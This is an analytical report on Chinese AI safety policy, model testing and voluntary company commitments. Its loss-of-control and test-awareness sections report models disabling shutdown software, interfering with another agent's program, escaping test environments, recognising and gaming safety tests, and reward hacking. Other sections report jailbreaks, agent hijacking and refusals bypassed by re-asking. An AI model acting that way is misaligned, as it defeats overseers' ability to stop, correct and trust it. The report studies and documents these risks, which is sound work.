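CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, has tested the behaviour of Chinese models since April 2024. CAICT and the AIIA recruit companies, which register for a round of tests and receive certificates afterwards. Writing in ChinAI in 2025, Ding compared three Chinese safety benchmarks and found that CAICT updated its own most regularly. CAICT usually publishes results without naming the models, so customers cannot use the results to avoid a bad model.

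In the first quarter of 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on phones and other personal devices. According to AI Safety in China, these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Because CAICT tested both behaviours in the same round, the results can usefully be compared, and they suggest that an agent can decline to write something offensive and still do something dangerous with the tools it controls.

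CAICT's July 2025 test of coding models was more specific. It covered two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family:

| CAICT's rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models therefore posed at least a medium risk by CAICT's own scale.

Even on content, the results are mixed. ChinAI describes a joint test by CAICT and Ant Group in which 6 percent of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it can produce forbidden material even when its final answer is acceptable. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent when testers tried to manipulate it. Separately, researchers at Peking University found that certain odd inputs could trap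 R1 in endless reasoning, which is mainly a nuisance for users but expensive for whoever pays for the computing power.

How well a model performs on content also depends on who is judging. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists censorship among the faults of DeepSeek's models. In a later test, CAISI (2025) measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with, and treated a higher score as more censorship. An answer about Taiwan that helps a chatbot complete its filing in China could therefore count against the same model in a CAISI evaluation.

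In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its benchmark, which adds frontier risks such as deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China notes that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list of risks. The authorities have started building another benchmark, with data leaks and false answers among the concerns, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

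### Cyberattacks

American and British government testers provide the most detailed public results on Chinese models and cyberattacks. CAISI, the American agency, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 later. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares both models with older American ones. The two agencies jointly assessed Moonshot's flagship in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

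| Tester and model | Main cyber tests | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking puzzles, from a set of 285 | Solved an estimated 32%; GPT-5.5 solved 71% | No test |
| CAISI: GLM-5.2 | 41 software flaws to exploit; 30 malicious requests | Scored 21% on the flaws; GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview 57% | Refused most malicious requests, but none of the 10 exploit tasks used to test safeguards |
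| UK AISI: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks with five attempts each; a simulated company network | 4 to 7 months behind leading closed models | Little obstacle |
| UK AISI and CAISI: Kimi K3 | 41 software flaws; ten attempts on the same network | Scored 32% on the flaws; completed the network attack once | Did not prevent attempts |

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious requests, each of which stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose. It also withstood most jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw. The model seems to be better at recognising harmful intent than dangerous tasks.

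Refusing all requests to write exploits would hinder defenders, who write them to check whether a flaw is serious. A company with a closed model can give trusted defenders more access and watch for suspicious users. Once Z.ai has published GLM-5.2's weights, it can't do either for copies that other people run.

The comparison with American models is also uneven. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai may use in its online service, while the American models kept their filters for ordinary users in the safeguard tests. The results may therefore understate the safety of Z.ai's own service, but they realistically reflect what someone with the downloaded weights can do.

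GLM-5.2 did well against agent hijacking through hidden instructions, one of the dangers in the OpenClaw warnings. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and none succeeded. The model also resisted new attacks better than the other open-weight models in the test, though not as well as closed American ones. This resistance protects users from outsiders, but it doesn't stop a malicious user.

The British results on safeguards were similar. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The model's low price may make the problem worse. One long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on this test, but an attacker could afford to run it many more times.

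Kimi K3 got further than either in the simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was built with a route for the attacker, so a well-protected company would be much harder to break into. On the 41 software flaws, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious result. The best models gained it on 20 flaws on average.

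These results are becoming outdated, since Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax have all released newer models. The 2026 gap was already narrower than the 6 to 10 months UK AISI had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Moonshot's curbs on cyber offence may have improved its later models or its online service, but not the copies of K3 that people already have.

### Biology

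There is less public evidence on biological risks. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered less often than other Chinese models in the test, but far more often and in more detail than the American models. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI graded whether GLM-5.2 complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. The test therefore shows that the model's safeguards are weak, but not that it would help someone make a weapon. An uplift trial could give better evidence on that question.

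GLM-5.2's lead over other Chinese models also shows that companies under the same binding rules can get different results. Z.ai's safety training may be better, or the model may refuse these questions for some other reason.

### Loss of control

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks across Chinese and foreign models. Its first results, published in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, showed that the highest risk score reached by any model had risen over the previous year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the period and later fell in some areas.

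Because these figures track the worst model so far, they can rise while most models improve. More capable models can also be more dangerous even if their safeguards stay the same. In the monitor's report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the monitor on 19 July. By August, the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

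Fangcun AI, a Beijing testing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, reported similarly mixed results for DeepSeek in October. It ran 34 evaluations on V4.1 Flash to test whether an agent using the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that V4.1 did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including some on blackmail and dangerous tools.

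In one test, Fangcun warned V4.1 that it was about to be shut down, and the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of runs. That fell to 2 percent when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers thought the model could still put finishing a job ahead of caution.

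One clear instruction cut the failure rate from 39 to 2 percent, which is partly encouraging. But a business using the model would have to know to include that instruction, and a 2 percent rate still means many failures if thousands of agents are running. DeepSeek did not fund the tests or give Fangcun special access. The results are therefore more independent, but Fangcun could test only the version that DeepSeek offers to all developers.

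The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory runs more ambitious tests, which cover risks such as self-replication, deception and AI that carries out AI research without supervision. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning, while crossing a "red line" should stop a model's development or release. In an earlier edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, every model stayed below the red lines. The laboratory updated its methods in the 2026 edition, citing the rapid pace of AI development.

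### When a model recognises the test

All these results are less reliable if a model recognizes that it is being tested. Fangcun said that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognize this. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

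Neo Research, the group behind this finding, saw the same ability in Kimi K2.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score of any model the group tested, at nearly 80 percent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Clement Neo, the group's co-founder, said the main difference was that Western companies such as Anthropic had invested heavily in research on the problem, while Chinese companies had concentrated on capability.

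A model may recognise a test without behaving better because of it. To prove that recognition affects behaviour, testers would have to show that the same model acts differently when it believes the situation is real. Models could also recognise China's filing tests and behave better during them, since a long series of questions about subversion, pornography and terrorism does not look much like an ordinary conversation.

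## Does company practice follow when officials turn to catastrophic risks?

Version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 14 September 2026, describes models that recognise an evaluation and then deliberately perform worse or hide what they have done. By then Chinese officials had been writing about such dangers for two years, nearly always in non-binding documents. Companies were also starting to act on frontier risks. The best-documented step was Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the GLM-5.3 weights, weeks before version 3.0 came out, but there is no public sign that a rule or an official request prompted it.

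### Three versions of the framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The framework covered faults in the technology, dangers from its use, and indirect effects on society such as lost jobs. Catastrophic risks were a small part of it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, TC260 mentioned that AI could help malicious people learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons and, in extreme scenarios, could become self-aware and escape human control.

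Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. TC260 also warned that open-weight models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. In response to those risks, TC260 asked only for better assessment of how flaws in a base model spread to products built on it.

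In version 3.0, TC260 cited industry reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, and of models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It devoted a section to AI agents and an appendix to managing their risks. It also called for work on shared international norms for catastrophic risks, but did not say what those norms should require.

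None of the three versions binds a company. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but is a benchmark that regulators may follow. A company that ignores it may therefore have to explain why at its next inspection.

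Parts of the framework can also become binding later. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of the listed standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the following autumn. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale of use.

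Work on catastrophic risks has moved more slowly than work on labelling. AI Safety in China noted that the first national AI security standards, finalised in 2025, still concentrated on current harms. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on China National Radio's website 央广网, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that models' safety guardrails urgently needed regular professional testing. Li Yangchun, from another institute that helped draft version 3.0 of the framework, described a system of company self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. If regulators carry out those checks and cover dangerous capabilities, the framework will matter much more to companies than its legal status suggests.

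### From a "medium-low priority" to Xi's speech

On 24 November 2025 CAICT published a report that ranked AI risks for government attention. According to AI Safety in China, the ranking combined the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe and likely dangers that current systems already pose ranked highest. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority. CAICT rated loss of control "medium-low" because it seemed unlikely in the near term and would require technology that was still immature, though the harm would be very great.

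That is a reasonable way to divide a small budget, but a risk that depends on future technology will rank low until the technology arrives, and by then there may be too little time to build defences. CAICT partly allowed for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Even so, its description was out of date less than ten months later, when TC260 was citing models that had resisted shutdown.

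CAICT took cyberattacks more seriously. In its own tests of coding models, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts. The report did not discuss nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed them in public. Three days later, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", so different parts of the government were evidently worried about different things.

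Officials' concern grew in 2026. In January, Xi warned a study session of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, about loss of control over future technologies in general. In May, an interviewee in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not made up their minds about it. On 17 July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi applied the phrase "loss of control" to AI for the first time in any known speech. He called for new laws, technical monitoring, emergency response and better measures against loss of control. He also encouraged open source.

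Specialists writing for DigiChina disagreed about what he meant. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, pointed out that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and doubted that the speech showed concern about AI developing aims of its own. Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, saw a subtle but real change. She argued that officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models were far behind, but no longer can. Kendra Schaefer, of the research firm Trivium China, expected more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

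A speech by Xi creates no legal duty for Z.ai or DeepSeek, but it signals to every ministry that the subject has become important. Officials issued several warnings in the following weeks. By 10 September the CAC had flagged both loss of control and AI-related biological risks, according to AI Safety in China. The CAC decides which chatbots can launch, so companies have more reason to listen to it than to a research institute, but its warnings don't set a test that companies can pass or fail.

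The minister of state security called for a system to control AI risks in the same month, and version 3.0 came out four days after the newsletter's report on the CAC. *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), an AFP report in Gulf News, attributes the new concern to the top models' hacking ability. Warnings by researchers at the American developer Anthropic had also attracted attention in China, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

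These foreign influences make the timeline harder to interpret. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Chinese officials and engineers could both read about the incident. If both groups then became more careful, they may have done so without either influencing the other.

### The order of events

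| 2026 | Officials | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| July | Xi warns of loss of control over AI (17 July) | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 (16 July) and publishes its weights (27 July) |
| August | | Z.ai holds back the GLM-5.3 weights |
| September | CAC flags loss of control and biological risks; TC260 publishes version 3.0 | |
| October | Commerce and science ministries propose export controls on some AI technology | DeepSeek's work on reward hacking and Moonshot's cyber limits are reported |
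| Around 1 December | | DeepSeek publishes a policy on releasing its most advanced models |

Most of the company decisions came after Xi's speech, as we would expect if companies were following official attention. Only those made from October onwards came after the more specific warnings in September.

### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, without changing the model's design. Part of that training was practice at finding security flaws in controlled environments. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent, just above the best American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 percent, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and 78 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company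 DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws and had not aimed for such a large rise in its ability to exploit them.

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it said the model was so capable at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safety and security controls. Axios reports that selected security partners received access in controlled environments. Z.ai also opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that its models had found, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software, and offered to scan open-source projects for more.

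Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 but was already selling access to the model. Subscribers could use it from $18 a month, and other companies could build on it through Z.ai's API. The security partners may have had a version with fewer restrictions, which would explain why they needed a separate programme. Z.ai also published the weights of a smaller related model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while it was still holding back those of the main model. It had first offered Flash anonymously as Ox Alpha.

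Z.ai planned to publish the full weights in late August. The Axios and DeepLearning.AI articles appeared before then, so they cannot confirm that the company published them on schedule. Neither article gives results from the two weeks of tests or a score that would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private. Without such a threshold, Z.ai could use the tests to improve the release but might have published the weights whatever the results. OpenAI and Anthropic are more restrictive. They require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work, and have set no date for lifting the requirement.

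Two weeks could still help, because if Z.ai's partners found a serious flaw in that time and the software's owner fixed it, it would stay fixed once the weights were public. But Z.ai acknowledged that after that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

No Chinese rule required the delay. The binding tests apply to services for the public, and Z.ai was already selling access to the model. There is also no public evidence that officials asked for the delay. But Z.ai knew officials were worried, because it had attended the Ministry of Commerce's meetings about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. A company in that position might delay a release, hoping to avoid a formal restriction.

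Foreign scrutiny explains the decision at least as well. In June, GLM-5.2 caused a stir in the United States just as the leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would greatly increase cyber threats within months (Axios, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). By July, people in Washington were discussing a ban on open-weight models from certain countries. Z.ai had a lot to lose from such a ban. Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, said it had to publish its models to enter the American market because customers there would not accept its API alone (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

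Z.ai may also have had less defensive motives. Anthropic had already given defenders early access to its Mythos model, so Z.ai had an example to follow. The scores may have alarmed Z.ai's engineers. Delaying a model because it is too good at hacking also advertises its abilities. Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, and it could point to Hugging Face, which had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face itself after American models refused to help.

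On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page.

### Moonshot's cyber limits

Moonshot had also left a gap between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. It published them after 11 days, a day ahead of schedule, and Cheung and Wang mention no safety reason for the wait. Z.ai's two-week gap was therefore unusual more for the explanation that came with it than for its length.

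In July, American and British government testers found that the safeguards on Moonshot's K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. By 29 October, Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for offensive cyber work, according to AI Safety in China. No binding Chinese rule limits how much a model may help with hacking, and no official is known to have asked Moonshot to set a limit.

The timing fits several explanations. The government testers had published an embarrassing result three months earlier. The commerce ministry had proposed its export controls on 16 October, citing AI that can write malicious software as one reason. But a company could hardly have designed new limits in response in under two weeks unless it had already started. Moonshot may also have found customers misusing its service.

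Commercial self-interest is a weaker explanation for Moonshot's restrictions on Kimi than it was for Z.ai. Security teams also need working exploits, so Moonshot risks losing some of them as customers. That makes it more likely that the company acted out of concern about misuse or about what a government might do.

### DeepSeek and agents that game their rewards

DeepSeek's work on reward hacking concerns a different problem. Developers train agents by scoring their attempts at tasks and adjusting the model to do more of whatever scored well. An agent told to repair a program until all the tests pass might therefore learn to delete the tests. On 15 October, AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing such behaviour.

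Z.ai worked on the same problem with GLM-5.3, using one AI agent to grade another's attempts at a task. The grader's verdict counted only if it had accepted a correct solution to the task and rejected both an unfinished solution and an untouched one. A grader that approved everything would fail this check, so its verdicts could not reward cheating.

This work is relevant to loss of control because a model that breaks rules for a higher score in training may do the same when it has access to real systems, a risk TC260 described in version 3.0. But DeepSeek would have good reason to do this work even if nobody worried about loss of control. Customers who pay for working software do not want an agent that deletes their tests, and a model that learns to cheat in training learns less about programming.

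No known rule or official request explains the work, and its timing is little help, because the research preceded publication and may well have begun before the September warnings. The decision to publish is a little more revealing, because DeepSeek could have kept the improvement to itself. According to Tsinghua CISS, a research centre for international security, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had both recently spoken in public about highly advanced AI and the need for safety evaluation. It is hard to tell from outside whether they did so because the subject had become politically safe after Xi's speech or because their own models had become more capable.

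DeepSeek's December policy on releasing its most advanced models fits the official timeline better. It came after the CAC's warnings and version 3.0, and deals with the decision officials had been discussing since the summer.

### Why safeguards do not travel with the weights

Requests made through Z.ai's API for GLM-5.3 go to Z.ai's computers, where the company can check them, block dangerous answers and close the user's account. These safeguards don't cover people who download the weights, who can run the model, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* puts it, "outside the bounds of the developer's app". Moonshot's cyber limits would also not cover downloaded models if the company applied them only to its own service.

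Refusal training is different because it changes the model's weights, so a downloaded copy will still refuse some requests. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, warns that the copy's new owner can train those refusals away. If Z.ai later finds a better safeguard, it can update its own service but not the copies on other people's machines.

In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledged that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticised closed models, whose makers set the safety rules alone and leave outsiders little chance to check them.

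An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang there was less reason to worry because few people have enough computing power to run the largest Chinese models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and the United States, which does, has stronger models of its own. Hardware is a barrier, since GLM-5.3's 753 billion parameters would take up roughly 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. But an attacker can rent a server, and may not need to run the model on a large scale. The engineer was also talking about threats to China, and a hospital in another country may be a much easier target.

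### Proposals for tiers

Several Chinese legal scholars support regulating open models in tiers, from simple filing to outright closure. Chen Bing of Nankai University argued for this in May 2026 at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the approach to the public. The October export proposal covers only the transfer of technology abroad and does not address whether a model is safe enough for anyone to download.

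Huang Li, another scholar, has suggested a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons, or could be used to find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would have barred the publication of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai advertised for that ability. It would also bar many weaker models, since most good programming models can find some flaws. A workable rule would need a threshold and someone with the skill and authority to test models against it.

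Officials also lack the legal power to stop a dangerous model. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed a law that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, temporarily suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI systems. He admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law now. Officials could probably stop a release without such a law, given how much the companies depend on them. Graham Webster of Stanford University, writing in Tech Policy Press, infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

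They also had reasons to want those models published. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, and outside developers can help improve open models, while Chinese chipmakers can adapt their chips to them. Government bodies, banks and the armed forces can run an open model on secret data without an internet connection, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. At the Supreme People's Court's roundtable, Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, but worried that nobody can recall them after release.

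Some companies already keep their best models closed, mostly for money. ByteDance does not publish its Doubao models. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites Moonshot employees as saying that the company's researchers favoured open release while its marketing staff wanted the higher revenue from closed models. If Chinese laboratories stop publishing their best models next year, revenue may be a bigger reason than safety policy.

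Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model can help create a dangerous pathogen could persuade officials to restrict open releases. He suggests they have felt able to wait because the leading Chinese open models are generally thought to be about six months behind the American ones, so American companies should run into any new danger first, giving Beijing time to react. GLM-5.3 weakens that argument because it had already caught up at finding flaws, though it was still behind at turning them into attacks.

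## How do voluntary safety commitments compare with state pressure?

Chinese AI companies have also promised to do safety work that no rule requires, mostly in pledges organised by bodies close to the government. Leading American companies have made more specific promises about catastrophic risks, but in 2026 several of these companies weakened the most demanding promise. By then, some governments had begun turning parts of those promises into law.

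### What Chinese companies promised

| Date | Pledge | Organiser | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or "Seoul commitments" | British and South Korean governments | 20 so far, 3 of them Chinese |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | AIIA and CAICT | 17 at launch, 22 by January 2026 |
| July 2025 | China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework | CnAISDA, led by CAICT | Sources disagree |
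| February 2026 | Agent safety commitments | AIIA | 13 |
| July 2026 | Pact on AI agents and personal data | China Internet Association | 31 |

The Seoul commitments are the strictest of these. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) lists the Chinese signatories as Zhipu, MiniMax and the start-up 01.AI. Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a company cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it is not supposed to develop or release the model.

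The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the AIIA pledge, has six parts:

- **Risk management:** appoint a safety leader and team, set "realistic" risk baselines and take appropriate measures when releasing open-source models.
- **Testing:** have specialists attack each model before it is released or updated.
- **Data:** look for poisoned training data, encrypt business data and control who can see it.
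- **Infrastructure:** carry out regular break-in tests and prepare for incidents.
- **Transparency:** disclose safety measures and explain what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
- **Research:** study risks in new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud business, but not Moonshot. The commitments leave them a lot of discretion. Each company decides what a realistic baseline is, and the testing section mentions industry, education, healthcare, finance and law but not weapons or cyberattacks.

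Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the AIIA's, because some of the wording is identical. The AIIA text asks for more on data and infrastructure security and, unlike the Seoul text, has a line on open-source releases. But it has no red lines, which Singer suggests the government may have found too restrictive when it was trying to show that it welcomed AI.

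CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) repeats most of the AIIA text. It adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and high-risk situations. Zhang and colleagues think this promise may refer to catastrophic misuse.

The new text also dropped the phrase about uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, so it covers loss of control less than the AIIA pledge does, though it covers misuse better. This is odd because, as AI Frontiers reported, CnAISDA's founding document called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The companies' framework contains no such thresholds.

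In February 2026, 13 companies signed a separate AIIA pledge on agent safety. According to AI Safety in China, the alliance had been working on the subject since before OpenClaw became popular. A narrower pact from July 2026 aims to standardise how agents collect, process and use personal data, and its first signatories include Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026).

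### What the 2025 disclosures contain

In July 2025, 18 companies published accounts of how they were carrying out the AIIA commitments. CAICT, which collected the accounts on a website, counted 43 examples of company practice in a January 2026 report. The examples cover safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, methods of attacking models and emergency response. If each example came from a single company, the companies gave an average of about 2.4 each, though the pledge has six parts.

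CAICT's report also describes work at individual signatories, though it does not say whether these examples come from the disclosures:

- Alibaba manages risks throughout a product's life, with checks on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.
- A Tencent laboratory built a tool that can check 30 kinds of AI software component for known flaws.
- iFlytek reviews the code of its training platform and tries to break into it.
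- Ant Group's assistant Zhi Xiaobao has filters that analyse a user's intentions and emotions.

This is useful security work. Iflytek's break-in tests, for instance, could make a powerful model harder to steal. But none of the examples includes a threshold for how dangerous a model would have to be before the company held it back. To show how a company can set rules for frontier risks, CAICT used OpenAI as its example.

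To judge whether a company has kept its testing promise, an outsider would need to know which model it tested, for which dangers, what it found and what result would have stopped the release. Companies rarely publish this much. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. They also cite a report that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but had not made the tests public.

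As far as CAICT's report shows, nobody has systematically checked whether the disclosures are true, though it suggests that future tests could do so. Outsiders could start without new tests. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the public behaviour of 16 companies against a detailed rubric for eight promises that companies made to the American government in 2023. A similar rubric for the AIIA's six areas would at least separate the companies that described a working procedure from those that restated the promise.

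### How voluntary are the pledges?

Companies are formally free to refuse the AIIA pledge, but CAICT, which tests their models, also drafted the pledge and collects the reports. When CAICT announced the July 2025 framework, it said it would work with the signatories on further disclosures and testing.

Companies may also sign because they expect the pledge to become a rule. Singer points out that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials wrote recommendations and a joint industry pledge. These became the basis of China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that joins early has more time to prepare and perhaps a chance to influence the wording.

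Governments were behind the best-known Western pledges too. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) even stated that companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The main difference was in what else the government controlled. An American company did not need the White House's permission to launch a chatbot, while a Chinese company needs the CAC's. (CAICT belongs to a different ministry, so refusing its pledge would not automatically endanger a filing.)

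The contrast has become less sharp. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release, citing national security. American developers now also have to consider how officials might react to a launch.

Chinese companies seem to have some freedom not to sign voluntary safety commitments. Moonshot was not among the AIIA's first signatories, and there is no public sign that officials punished it. Some executives also make promises that no ministry is known to have requested. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute found no corporate leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind among the signatories.

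### Did Chinese companies keep their promises?

Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A reader replied that the article was highly misleading, because DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they were implementing their commitments. The two sides were talking about different documents:

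| Claim | Document concerned | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No Chinese signatory fulfilled its commitments | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had not published the promised frameworks |
| Companies reported on their safety work | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | CAICT counts 18 companies and 43 examples |
| DeepSeek was absent from the "second round" | CnAISDA framework, July 2025 | Sources disagree about who signed |

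Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both the AIIA pledge and the Seoul commitments. Each could have kept the first while breaking the second, so the July disclosures do not refute the criticism about Seoul. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so it cannot have broken them.

The evidence is fairly consistent that Z.ai has not published a Seoul framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from an American group that tests AI models, lists 12 companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. A table from the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 recorded Z.ai's framework as published, but the institute's July 2026 index reports that Z.ai has not published one. The earlier entry was probably a mistake, or counted something less than a full framework.

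Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had published no framework: all three Chinese signatories and five of the other 17. Saying that none of the Chinese signatories fulfilled the commitments is a broader claim than saying that none published a framework, because the commitments include internal work that outsiders cannot easily check.

The argument about DeepSeek is harder to settle because the sources conflict. Elmgren, Singer and Guest treated its absence from the July 2025 round of commitments as a bad sign. The reader replied that there was no second round to sign, only a plan for future work. Yet the Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek as a signatory of the July framework, and Zhang and colleagues say the framework's signatories included five companies that had not signed in December.

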